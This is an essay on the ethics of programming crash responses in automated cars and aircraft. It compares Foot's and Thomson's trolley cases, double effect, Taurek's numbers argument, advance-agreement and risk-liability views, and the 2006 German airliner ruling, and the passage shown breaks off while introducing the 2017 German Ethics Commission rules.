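# Casualty minimisation and moral constraints in automated emergency steering

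## The pilot's choice and what it asks of automated steering

Automated emergency steering is the control of a vehicle by software when a crash is imminent or unavoidable. A car that cannot brake in time can often still turn, and an aircraft that has lost its engines can usually still glide and bank. The vehicle's path then determines who gets hurt, so someone has to decide beforehand how the software should choose. One policy, casualty minimisation, is to take the option with the fewest expected deaths or injuries, whoever suffers them. A constraint on harm instead rules out some ways of harming people, even when they would reduce the total.

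Philosophers have argued about the human version of this choice since 1967, when Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* described a pilot whose aeroplane is about to crash and who must decide whether to steer from a more to a less inhabited area. The example takes up half a sentence before the paper moves on to someone else's choice.

Foot compared the pilot with a judge facing rioters who demand a culprit for a crime and threaten bloody revenge on one section of the community if they don't get one. Nobody knows who committed the crime, so the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. To make the two cases as similar as possible, Foot replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone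 on the track he chooses will die. She also had the mob hold five hostages, so that the driver and the judge each face a choice between one death and five.

Most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, yet most are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man. Foot asks why these reactions differ when the numbers are the same. The corruption of justice cannot fully explain the difference, because the horror remains if a private individual kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal. Lillehammer points out in *The Trolley Problem* (2023) that philosophers generally use "the trolley problem" to mean this comparison between two cases, not the driver's choice alone. Unfortunately, popular discussions of self-driving cars often include the tram case but omit the judge's, which is the one that puts a limit on casualty minimisation.

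### Double effect, and why Foot gave it up

One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. It holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect may be permissible even when causing the same harm intentionally would not be. A harm is intended if it is either the agent's end or a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions: the act is good or indifferent in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough.

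The driver passes because steering a tram is innocent in itself, he is trying to spare five men, and the sixth man's death does nothing to help them. He would have preferred an empty side track. The judge fails because his plan works only if the innocent man dies. Foot illustrated the difference by imagining that the victim survives at first. If the man on the track finds a foothold on the tunnel wall and escapes the tram, the driver does not jump down and brain him with a crowbar. If the judge's victim proves hard to hang, however, the judge must have him killed some other way.

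Foot had once found the case for double effect conclusive. The doctrine separated the driver from the judge, and it also seemed to protect against blackmail. If only outcomes count, a tyrant can make it someone's duty to torture one man by threatening to torture five. The doctrine also doesn't excuse every harm that people foresee but don't intend. Merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil don't aim at anyone's death, but Foot counted them as murderers because earning a living doesn't justify the sale.

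Foot changed her mind because of a case where the doctrine gives the wrong answer. Five hospital patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. His death would be purely a side effect, of no use to anyone, and the numbers are again five to one, so double effect should permit making the gas just as it permits steering toward the man on the side track. Foot thought the hospital plainly may not do it. If she is right, something other than intention distinguishes the two cases.

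### Negative and positive duties

Her replacement rests on two kinds of duty, a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to help them.

The driver has a negative duty not to injure any of the six men on the tracks, but he will run somebody down whichever way he steers. With negative duties on both sides, Foot wrote, "he should do the least injury he can". If the judge does nothing, the mob does the killing, so his duty to the hostages is to help them, and he can do that only by injuring a man himself. People do not in general have the same duty to help as to refrain from injuring, so the driver's answer does not apply to the judge. Even a parent, whose duty to help is at its strictest, may not commit murder to bring food to starving children. The hospital with the gas is in the judge's position too, which is why the side-effect death there seems so different from the death on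 the track.

So casualty minimisation is the right rule for Foot's driver, but only because he will injure someone whatever he does. Foot gave negative duties priority, but she expressly declined to say that injuring one person to aid others is always wrong, whatever the balance of harm and benefit. She also said it may matter whether the person about to suffer is "uninvolved in the threatened disaster". In automated steering, the uninvolved people are those who neither use the vehicle nor helped create the danger, such as a pedestrian on the pavement or a resident under a flight path.

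Elizabeth Anscombe, Foot's friend and colleague, replied in the same issue of the *Oxford Review* that Foot gave too much weight to numbers. Foot had said that a doctor with a scarce drug must save five patients who each need a fifth of the dose rather than one who needs all of it. Anscombe argued that the doctor would wrong nobody by saving the one. This is a good objection about rescue, but it is weaker against the tram case, because the driver is not rescuing anyone and the people on whichever track he takes have a complaint against him.

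Foot kept revising her view. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), she returned to the pilot and said he has a duty to steer, if he can, towards a less crowded street. By then she was explaining such cases by the difference between diverting a deadly sequence of events and starting a new one. On this view, people may divert a flood to an area where fewer will drown, but may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more. A year later she took back part of her attack on double effect. Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, quotes her admission that she had "wrongly, as I now think" denied any moral relevance to the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains why she wanted this distinction. A doctor who withholds a drug from a patient in order to use his organs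 lets him die without killing him, and only the doctor's intention shows what is wrong with that.

This last revision probably matters little for a steering system, because hardly any manoeuvre depends on somebody's death to succeed. A swerve onto the pavement would work just as well if the pavement were empty, so nearly all the harm is a side effect, and a ban on intended harm would rule out almost no manoeuvres. The harder issue is whether a swerve diverts a danger or creates one. Judith Jarvis Thomson's later version of the tram case raises this issue by replacing the driver with a bystander at the switch.

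### What the tram leaves out

Foot's tram is a cleaner case than her pilot, and the cleaning removed things that a designer has to put back.

The most important thing these cases leave out is uncertainty. Foot wrote that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, but she deliberately set this aside because some of the medical cases she cared about do have certain outcomes. The car versions keep the certainty but lack that reason for it. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses the familiar story of a car that must either hit a child in the road or strike a tunnel entrance and kill its occupant, and observes that media coverage tends to start from such pairs of almost certainly fatal crashes.

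A real pilot knows much less about what will happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that coming down over the town carries a one in ten chance of killing five people, while the only usable field outside it ends at a farmhouse and carries a one in two chance of killing one. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 either way (0.1 × 5 and 0.5 × 1). Steering for the less inhabited area, which was good advice when every hit was fatal, does not reduce expected deaths here, and the right choice depends on how far the pilot can trust the two estimates.

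Foot's tram also has no passengers, and its driver seems to be in no danger, whereas an aeroplane may be full. Its pilot might have to choose between a road, where the people on board would have a fair chance but motorists might die, and a wood, where almost all the risk falls on those on board. The pilot is one of them, and a person may accept a danger to his own life that he has no right to impose on a passenger. Software has no life to risk, but it has occupants to protect. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe problems at both extremes. A car that minimises total damage will sometimes injure its own occupant more severely to spare others, and few people will want to own it. A car that mainly protects its occupant may give pedestrians little weight, because hitting a pedestrian generally hurts the occupant less than hitting another vehicle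 does.

### Two machines, programmed in advance

Two kinds of machine now stand where the pilot stood. In an automated road vehicle the relevant part is the planner, the software that generates possible paths and selects one, which the car then follows by steering, braking and accelerating. In some aircraft it is an emergency autoland, a certified system that picks an airport and lands the aircraft when the pilot cannot. (Researchers have also designed aircraft planners that weigh the people on the ground.)

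With either machine, people make the choice long before the emergency, and they make it for many emergencies at once. They cannot avoid making it, because a car in an unavoidable accident will react in some way, whether its programmers dealt with the case explicitly or left it to the general set-up of the driving controls (Hübner and White, *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, 2018).

A rule that covers many crashes also has effects that can't be seen in any single crash. Gerdes and Thornton borrow an example from Noah Goodall, the engineer who criticised the trolley stories. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so minimising expected harm means hitting him. Once every car follows that policy, wearing a helmet makes a rider more likely to be hit. Fewer riders will then wear one, and more people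 could die over a year, even though the policy looks best in each crash.

Deciding in advance does strengthen the case for casualty minimisation in one respect. While the programmers are at work, there is no particular man on the side track. If every road user is equally likely to be among the five or to be the one, the rule that kills fewest gives each of them the best odds of surviving, so each has a reason to agree to it. But that assumption is doubtful, because someone who walks everywhere bears the risk from automated cars without ever riding in one, and residents under a flight path may never fly.

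Car makers also have to consider responsibility, which discussions of the trolley problem usually set aside. This is one of the important differences that Nyholm and Smids identify between the trolley problem and programming cars for crashes in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. Nyholm (2023) gives a classroom example in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. When a student asks whether the person at the switch would go to prison, the teacher usually says to ignore that, but car makers can't. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its test cars collided with a bus in 2016. Tesla denied all responsibility when a man died that year in a car running on Autopilot, and Uber offered a settlement to the family of the pedestrian its test car killed in Arizona in 2018.

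Foot's duties are also hard to copy straight into a specification because, as Woollard observes in *The New Trolley Problem*, the immediate agent in these crashes is a machine. Foot's distinctions concern what one person does to another. How much it matters that someone designed a machine to do harm rather than allow it is a separate question. Woollard thinks the answer depends partly on open debates, such as what kind of agency an autonomous machine has, and that society may have to negotiate some of it.

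### Two kinds of efficiency, and how a planner scores a path

"Efficiency" can mean saving the most lives with the options left, which is the pilot's aim, or it can mean saving time or keeping traffic moving. An argument for one does not support the other. Nobody thinks the pilot may fly low over a crowded street to arrive sooner, but ordinary driving constantly involves milder trade-offs between safety and time. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* lists safety, legality and mobility among the values that human drivers balance. The two meanings sometimes overlap, as in a case that Nyholm recalls from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In 1996 she imagined an ambulance whose makers must program it in advance either always to put speed first, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so. Speed matters in this case because the ambulance carries dying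 patients.

Planners handle all such values with a small vocabulary. A cost function is the formula by which a planner scores each path, and the lowest score wins. A weight is the number that fixes how much one term in that formula counts against the others. A hard rule is a condition that removes a path from consideration whatever its score. Gerdes and Thornton give a simple cost function for a car that should follow a set line without jerking the wheel:

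J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here J is the score, and C₁ and C₂ are the weights. The planner checks the path at a series of points, and e(i) is the distance between the car and the desired line at point i. δ is the steering angle, so the second sum adds up how much the steering changes from each moment to the next. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from its line. An engineer could add a term for expected injuries in the same way, and would then have to choose a weight for it.

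Gerdes and Thornton match cost functions to consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, and hard rules to theories based on duties. Foot's two characters fit this scheme fairly well. Her driver has people on both tracks and should steer towards the smaller number, which suits a cost function. Her judge must rule out one of his options without weighing it, which calls for a hard rule.

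Hard rules reduce the second kind of efficiency. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks a car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When the programmers treat both lane boundaries as hard rules, the car brakes to a stop and stays there, becoming a bigger obstacle for the next driver than the one it stopped for. When they treat the boundaries as costs, the car can go round the obstacle.

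## Deciding which manoeuvres are ruled out whatever the numbers

Before an engineer sets any weights, someone has to decide which paths the planner should never score. A hard rule excludes those paths. Its philosophical counterpart is what Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, calls a side constraint, which takes priority over the greater good instead of being weighed against it. If driving onto an occupied pavement breaks a side constraint, a high weight on pavement injuries is not enough, because a large enough crowd in the road would outweigh it.

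Philosophers have proposed several tests for when harming someone breaks a constraint, and the tests disagree. Four cases show where:

- **Pilot:** an aeroplane is coming down on a crowded district, and whoever has the controls can steer it towards a less inhabited one.
- **Pavement:** a car's brakes have failed and five people are in the road ahead. The car can swerve and hit one person on the pavement.
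- **Wall:** the same car can hit a wall, which will kill its only passenger.
- **Airliner:** hijackers are flying a full passenger aeroplane at a crowded building, and a fighter pilot can shoot it down.

Every hit is fatal here, which real crashes are not, but the tests are easier to compare without probabilities.

### Foot's duties and Thomson's bystander

Under Foot's test, people may minimise casualties if they will injure someone whatever they do, but generally not if they would otherwise only fail to help. The pilot clearly passes because he is flying the aeroplane. The fighter pilot is not flying the airliner, so if he holds his fire, he only fails to help the people in the building, whom the hijackers are about to kill. He can help them only by killing the passengers, so the test seems to forbid shooting down the airliner.

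Foot made an exception that matters here, though. She imagined a fat man stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave with his head inside, so that he will drown with the party behind him unless they blast him out with dynamite. As he dies either way, she thought it reasonable to save the others. The same reasoning permits the shot if the passengers are certain to die anyway. But she also remarked that such certainties hardly ever exist, and that the shipwrecked sailors Dudley and Stephens were rescued soon after they killed and ate their cabin boy. Passengers sometimes overpower hijackers, too. (Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law permitting such a shot in 2006.)

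The two car cases depend on whether carrying straight on would count as injuring the five. Judith Jarvis Thomson's work made this question hard to avoid. In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), she gave the choice to Frank, a passenger who can turn the trolley after its driver has died of shock. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985) the driver has fainted, and a stranger strolling past can throw a switch. Her argument against Foot runs:

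1. If the bystander throws the switch, he kills one person. If he doesn't, he kills nobody and lets five die.
2. He may throw the switch.
3. So killing one person is not always worse than letting five die.

The second premise is an intuition, and Thomson presented it as one. She then had to explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man and share his organs among five dying patients, which also kills one and saves five. Her answer was that the bystander takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one instead, by means that don't in themselves violate anyone's rights. Turning a trolley onto a side track wrongs nobody if the man there survives, whereas pushing a fat man off a footbridge to block the trolley wrongs him even if he isn't hurt. The surgeon doesn't divert a threat, because the organ failure that threatens his patients never threatens the young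 man.

Thomson supported this with two hospital cases in which saving five patients kills one. If lethal fumes from next door are drifting towards a room of five patients, she thought the staff may deflect them into a room with one. If the ceiling is about to fall on the five, she thought the staff may not prop it up with a machine that releases lethal fumes into the other patient's room. The death is a side effect in both cases, but only in the first do the staff divert an existing danger. She admitted that it was not clear to her why diverting an existing danger should have this special status, and she suspected that the bystander wrongs the one man, even if permissibly.

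Under this test, the controller may turn in all the steering cases, because the car or aeroplane is already about to kill the larger group and turning a wheel does not in itself wrong anybody. The test rules out using the missile in the airliner case, because a missile is a new danger. Kamm describes a similar case in which a driver can stop his trolley only with a bomb, a piece of which will kill a bystander, and she thinks he may not use the bomb.

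A real swerve is messier than a trolley changing tracks. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that a car leaving the road can have poor grip, roll over, hit obstacles, or cause further accidents that the system didn't foresee. The five people in the road never faced some of these dangers.

Thomson's 1976 paper also gives a reason to treat the pavement differently, which Hübner and White recall in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. Suppose the five are workmen who know their track is dangerous and get extra pay for it, while the one is a picnicker whom the mayor invited to lunch on the other track with a guarantee that it was safe. Thomson held that if the mayor is at the switch, the picnicker has the stronger claim against him, and the five should die. A pavement is a little like the picnicker's track, because the authorities that let cars onto the road also tell people on foot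 that they will be safe behind the kerb.

### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew the claim that the bystander may throw the switch. Her new argument adds a track on which the bystander himself is standing:

1. The bystander can turn the trolley onto the one man, turn it onto himself, or leave it alone. He may not make someone else pay for a good deed when he could pay for it himself.
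2. Nobody has to give up his life for five strangers, so he may leave the trolley alone.
3. Removing the option of dying himself gives him no new right over the man on the side track.
4. So the original bystander must let the five die.

A driver is different, because he kills the five if he doesn't turn. Kamm quotes the example Thomson used to show this, which is almost exactly the pavement and wall cases combined. A car's brakes fail with five people ahead, and the driver can steer right and kill one person or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he runs the five down, and "he cannot at all plausibly insist that he merely lets them die". Shaver (2011) explains in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that, on the 2008 view, a driver whose only options are to hit the five or the one must turn.

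Shaver thinks the argument about the bystander fails. Someone too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives is in no position to ask that sacrifice of anybody else, but he should still blacken another person's toenail if the alternative is five deaths. His unwillingness reflects on his character but doesn't make the act any less right. Shaver adds that if the bystander may decline the best option, dying himself, one would expect him to take the next best, and five deaths is surely the worst of the three.

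Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, disputes the first premise. Suppose one trolley is heading for you, another for a child called Bugsy and a third for a group of five, and you have a bazooka with two rounds. You may save yourself and the five, even though Bugsy dies and you could have died in his place. Anyone who thinks that diverting a trolley is like choosing whom to rescue will say the same about Thomson's three tracks. Nye is sympathetic to Thomson's conclusion, but notes that her argument will persuade only people who already think that diverting the trolley inflicts harm in the objectionable way. That seems right, and it leaves open whether the bystander may turn the trolley. The claim that the driver may turn it is more secure, since Foot and Thomson both accepted it throughout.

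### Is the software a driver or a bystander?

Under the 2008 view, software must leave the lane in the pavement and wall cases if it counts as a driver, but must stay in the lane and hit five people if it counts as a bystander.

A car that was already driving itself before an emergency seems to have the role of a driver. Thomson observed in 1985 that a trolley driver who drives into five people by "just sitting there, doing nothing" still kills them. The trolley company has also made him responsible for the safety of his passengers and of anyone else the trolley might harm. A firm that supplies driving software takes on much the same responsibility.

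Hübner and White suggest that the person who designs the algorithm is arguably closer to Thomson's bystander, since he makes decisions about a danger that other people face and he does not. But unlike a bystander, who just happens to be there, the designer helped put the car on the road. Kamm describes an intermediate case, in which a driver is thrown clear of his trolley and lands beside a switch, so that he can now only turn the trolley or let it run. She thinks he may turn it, because otherwise he will become the killer of the five people in its path. A manufacturer is in roughly the same position, because it started the car and kept a means of redirecting it.

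Systems that take over from a person are more like the bystander. Frank could take charge of the trolley after its driver died, and an emergency autoland takes charge when the pilot collapses. If that makes the autoland a bystander, the 2008 view forbids it to turn away from the crowded district, which is hard to believe. The obvious reply is that whoever takes the controls becomes the driver, but that makes Frank a driver too and weakens the distinction between driver and bystander on which the 2008 view depends.

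Woollard argues that the answer depends partly on how we think of the car. If we see it as an agent, we will say that it runs the five down, whereas if we see it as machinery in motion, we will ask what its makers did and when.

Braking in lane is a more ordinary case of the same issue. Suppose the car brakes too late and hits the five at a lower speed. Braking has reduced the harm, but the car has still done it, just as a driver who brakes too late and hits a pedestrian has hit him rather than merely let him be hit. This holds even though the car slows down as much as it can and does nothing new to the five. A policy of always staying in lane therefore needs a better defence than the claim that the car only allows harm.

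Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote as a doctoral candidate, argues that braking should be the default. One of his reasons is that nobody has convincingly explained why redirecting a trolley is permissible, so policymakers could drop the idea, as Thomson did. But Thomson dropped it for bystanders, and she held that the driver of a car may not simply carry on. Hölzer's other two arguments are better. One is that a car can seldom estimate the extra risk of an evasive move. The other is that these dilemmas would usually arise because somebody broke the traffic rules, so swerving would tend to endanger people who had kept them. Neither argument depends on braking being a way of allowing harm, but they are much weaker when the car can detect that its escape path is safe, or when the people in front of it did nothing wrong.

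Even a driver may not do just anything to reduce the number of people he kills. Kamm thinks he may not press a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path. Hölzer describes a road version by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, in which an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a small automated vehicle, with one passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair judge this impermissible. One reason, on Thomson's 1985 test, is that moving a person into the path of danger is in itself a wrong to him. A ban on using an occupied vehicle as a barrier is therefore a good candidate for a hard rule that applies whether or not the software counts as a driver.

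### Double effect applied to steering

Double effect permits a manoeuvre if the deaths it causes are only side effects and the lives saved are a serious enough reason to accept them. Thomson discussed a simple way to check whether a plan uses its victim, which is to remove the victim just before the agent acts and see whether the plan still works. An engineer could run this test in a simulator, unlike most tests of intention. The pilot, pavement and wall cases all pass this test.

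The small vehicle would block the runaway car just as well with nobody in it, so on this reasoning its passenger's death is, unfortunately, a side effect too. The same is true of the airliner, since a missile would bring down an empty one equally well. Public Discourse considers a fighter pilot who shoots down an airliner with 235 passengers and holds that he may or may not intend their deaths. Foot had made fun of this sort of reasoning in her cave story, where the explorers who dynamite the fat man might protest that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". An effect that close to what someone is aiming at seems to be part of the aim, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear answer has emerged about how close is too close.

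The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the difficulty by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because that serves his purpose. This test works for the man on the footbridge, whose body stops the trolley even if everyone hopes he survives. It helps less with the airliner, because the fighter pilot needs to hit the aircraft and has no use for the people in it.

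There is also some evidence that people decide what was intended after deciding what was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that we are readier to call a result intentional when we disapprove of it. Its example is an agent who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many people may feel that this agent intends the death, yet call the same death a side effect when the turn saves five people. If so, a designer can't use intention to work out whether a manoeuvre is wrong.

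Double effect is too permissive as well. Nye asks whether you may drive over Bugsy if that is the only way to reach five drowning people in time. Double effect would allow it, because his death would be a side effect of saving five people, but Nye finds the act about as abhorrent as taking his organs. The makers of an automated ambulance would therefore need a separate rule against it. Nye also argues that a series of eleven morally irrelevant changes leads from the trolley case to the transplant case, so diverting the trolley and taking the organs are either both permissible or both impermissible. He leans towards both being impermissible, which would rule out the swerve onto the pavement.

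One part of the doctrine helps in choosing between steering onto the pavement and steering into the wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Michael Walzer's requirement that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk themselves to reduce it. If the journey counts as the passenger's own undertaking, this requirement is a reason to steer into the wall.

### Do the numbers count at all?

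Under the tests so far, fewer deaths are better when no constraint applies. John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He argued that each person in danger could lose only their own life. Nobody suffers five deaths, so the five deaths are not worse for anyone than the single death is for the one who dies. Taurek concluded that if all six people have equally serious claims, a rescuer who can save either the five or the one should toss a coin to give everybody an equal chance.

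Taurek was writing about rescue, but Thomson thought it possible, though by no means certain, that he would also tell the trolley driver to toss a coin. She added that this would not solve Foot's puzzle, because someone would still have to explain why the driver may toss a coin and the surgeon may not. Taurek's view therefore removes the reason to swerve but not the constraint.

Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that equal concern is why numbers matter. If each person counts for one, five people count for five. T. M. Scanlon and Kamm have defended a version that doesn't add anything up. If there is one person on each side, tossing a coin is fair. If a second person is then added on the left and the rescuer still tosses the coin, the newcomer's life has made no difference to what she does, and he can reasonably complain. This is the better reply, because it accepts Taurek's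 point that nobody suffers more than one death.

Across a fleet, tossing a coin would also lead to more deaths. In a hundred crashes with five people on one side and one on the other, casualty minimisation would result in 100 deaths and a fair coin in an expected 300. A lottery that gives the five a five-in-six chance of being spared would result in about 167. Taurek himself accepted that a public rescue service may have to save the larger group if the people it serves would have agreed to that policy beforehand to improve their own chances.

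### What people would agree to in advance

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller built a case for casualty minimisation on this kind of agreement, and Hübner and White set it out in order to criticise it. Suppose that buyers could choose whether their cars protect the occupant above all or minimise total harm. Protecting the occupant is better for each buyer whatever the others choose, so nearly everyone ends up choosing it. Yet everyone would be safer if all the cars minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller conclude that the setting should be the same for all cars and mandatory. They then argue for a particular setting:

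1. Nobody knows which position he will occupy in a future crash, so he should treat every position as equally likely.
2. Everybody wants the lowest possible risk of death.
3. If all positions are equally likely, the policy with the fewest deaths gives each person the lowest risk.
4. So everybody would choose casualty minimisation.

A person who is equally likely to be any of the six in the pavement case has a five-in-six chance of dying if the car stays in lane and a one-in-six chance if it swerves. The economist John Harsanyi gave the general form of the argument. With N equally likely positions, and a utility of Uᵢ in position i, a person's expected utility is Σ(1/N)Uᵢ. This is the average utility, so a self-interested person who doesn't know his position will choose the policy with the highest average.

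The argument is powerful, but it leaves no room for constraints. It supports the swerve and the wall, and also the occupied barrier and the missile whenever these reduce deaths. Hübner and White compare it to John Harris's survival lottery, in which a computer randomly picks a healthy person to be killed whenever that person's organs would save two or more patients. The lottery is more likely to save each member of society than to kill them, but most people find it unacceptable. If they are right to reject it, then giving everyone a better chance of survival is not enough to justify killing someone, including on the road.

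The risks are also unequal. Imagine a town where 9,000 people go everywhere by car and 1,000 go everywhere on foot. Once a year, a car must either kill five of the car users in the road or swerve and kill one of the walkers. If cars stay in lane, each car user has a 1 in 1,800 chance of dying this way each year, and walkers have none. Swerving removes the car users' risk but gives each walker a 1 in 1,000 chance. The average risk falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000, but a walker who knows that he is a walker has every reason to vote against the policy.

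Gogoll and Müller wanted to rely only on self-interest and on what people really can't predict, but a walker can predict that he will be walking. A defender could tell him to reason as though he didn't know this. Harsanyi did require that kind of ignorance, but he did so because he thought fairness demanded it. Gogoll and Müller's argument therefore depends on either a false premise or a moral one, and the moral one brings back the problem of the survival lottery.

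Pedestrians also get less in return. Hübner and White point out that a person on the pavement or in a roadside café can reasonably expect to be safe, has not chosen to enter traffic, and does not share the advantages of self-driving cars. She may benefit if automated cars crash less often than human drivers do, which gives her a reason to accept the cars but not a rule that sends them onto the pavement.

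Hübner and White propose that the car must not bring uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce deaths, but should minimise harm among the people already involved. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" and don't choose between them. The uninvolved could be people who would be unharmed if the car took no action, or people who have a stronger claim to safety because they haven't entered traffic or accepted its risks.

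The pilot case is a reason to prefer the definition based on claims. People in the less inhabited district would be unharmed if the pilot did nothing, so the definition based on inaction would forbid him to steer towards them. It would also protect the passenger in the wall case at the expense of five people in the road. Under the definition based on claims, residents of both districts are equally uninvolved, so the pilot may spare the greater number. The passenger, who chose to travel by car, counts as involved.

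### Should those who create the risk bear more of it?

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, thinks that responsibility for the danger should decide who bears it. He imagines three students who race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by hitting a man walking along the footpath. Kauppinen says she must not, because the students created the danger and the man should not be harmed for their fun. He then replaces the students with three marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent onto an open road. The runners couldn't have known, so he thinks their rights are as strong as those of the man on the footpath, and the driver should hit him to save the three. Hübner and White's rule, by contrast, would protect the man on the footpath in both cases.

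His argument about passengers uses the same idea:

1. Even a careful user of a self-driving car knows, or should know, that it may put other people in danger, and could usually avoid using it at a reasonable cost.
2. Someone who knowingly takes part in creating a danger is liable to bear some of the harm, even if she is not to blame.
3. A third party who can direct unavoidable harm should direct it towards those who are liable.
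4. The programmer is a third party to the passenger and the pedestrian.
5. So the car should, by default, direct the larger share of the risk to its passenger.

This applies even when the numbers are equal, as when a car must either hit a sunbather in a park or drop its user into a ravine. A human driver might have a personal permission not to sacrifice herself, but a programmer can't claim one because his own life isn't at stake. Because a careful user's responsibility is small, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose by lottery, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of risking the user's life rather than the sunbather's.

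Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object to the first premise. They argue that the user whose car crashes did nothing that other users don't do, and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability. Somebody has to bear the harm, and the user, unlike the sunbather, chose an activity that foreseeably leads to such situations. That reply is fair for someone out for a Sunday drive, but it works less well for a passenger on the way to hospital with a heart attack, whose only alternative was to stay at home and perhaps die. Kauppinen's condition about reasonable cost would excuse such a person.

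Software can't apply much of Kauppinen's view. He accepts that present and near-future cars are unlikely to be able to tell reckless students from lost runners just before a crash. They can far more easily tell the passenger from a person on the pavement, so a designer could use the part of his view about passengers.

Kauppinen also shows that advance agreement need not lead to casualty minimisation. Following Scanlon, he asks which principles any individual could reasonably reject, comparing people's objections one at a time instead of averaging their risks. Someone who could easily have avoided creating the danger has a weaker objection than someone who had no part in it. So people bargaining over their own odds would choose the policy with the fewest deaths, but they would protect the pedestrian if each had a right to object. Which kind of agreement should count is a moral question that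 agreeing in advance cannot settle.

The table compares each manoeuvre with carrying straight on, or with holding fire in the airliner case. It uses the claims-based definition of uninvolved people.

| Test | Pilot | Pavement | Wall | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of duties, controller as driver | Steer away | Swerve | Hit the wall | Does not apply |
| Conflict of duties, controller as bystander | Hold course | Stay in lane | Stay in lane | Hold fire, unless the passengers will die anyway |
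| Diverting an existing danger | May steer away | May swerve, unless the pedestrian had an assurance of safety | May hit the wall | Hold fire |
| Double effect | May steer away | May swerve | May hit the wall | Disputed |
| Equal chances | Toss a coin | Toss a coin | Toss a coin | Numbers give no reason to fire |
| Advance agreement on the lowest average risk | Steer away | Swerve | Hit the wall | Fire |
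| Protecting uninvolved people | Steer away | Stay in lane | Hit the wall | Unclear |
| Risk creators bear more | Steer away | Swerve only if the five are blameless | Hit the wall, unless the five were reckless | No reason to put the risk on the passengers |

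## Meeting the legal limits on road vehicles

A manufacturer can't choose freely among these tests, because Germany, the EU and Great Britain all require approval before a driverless car may use public roads. The conditions for approval settle some of the disagreements between the tests. German lawyers could already draw on their highest court's ruling on the airliner case.

### The German airliner ruling

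In January 2003 an armed man took a motor glider, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Parliament responded with the Aviation Security Act, which let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use against human lives, if nothing else could avert the danger. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court declared that clause void, partly because the constitution did not let the government use military weapons for this purpose and partly because of what the clause meant for the passengers.

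The court relied on the right to life together with Article 1 of the Basic Law, which makes human dignity inviolable. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft can do nothing about their situation. If the state kills them to save people on the ground, the court held, it treats them as objects in somebody else's rescue. The judges considered the obvious replies and rejected them:

- Someone might argue that the passengers will die anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects a person's life and dignity however little time he has left. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could know enough about events on board.
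- Perhaps the passengers would consent, or accepted the risk when they boarded. The court dismissed this as an unrealistic fiction.
- Perhaps they have become part of the weapon. The court thought this reply openly treats people as things.
- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The court agreed, but held that the state may use only constitutional means to do it.

Foot allowed an exception for people who are certain to die, but the ruling does not. The judges accepted that the state could shoot down a plane carrying only the hijackers, since they created the danger and could end it by giving up. They left open whether a fighter pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime.

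It is hard to say how far this ruling applies to cars. The Basic Law binds public authorities, and a carmaker isn't one. But the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves driverless cars under an act of parliament, so the state would be endorsing whatever the software does. The court also took a broad view of what counts as using someone. The aircraft passengers' deaths would help nobody, yet the judges held that the state would be using them to save others. By that reasoning, they might also object to a swerve onto an occupied pavement, even though the doctrine of double effect would class the pedestrian's death as a side effect.

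### The Ethics Commission's rules

The German transport ministry put the question about cars to an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. Its 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, contains twenty rules. Rule 7 puts human life first, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents and has four parts:

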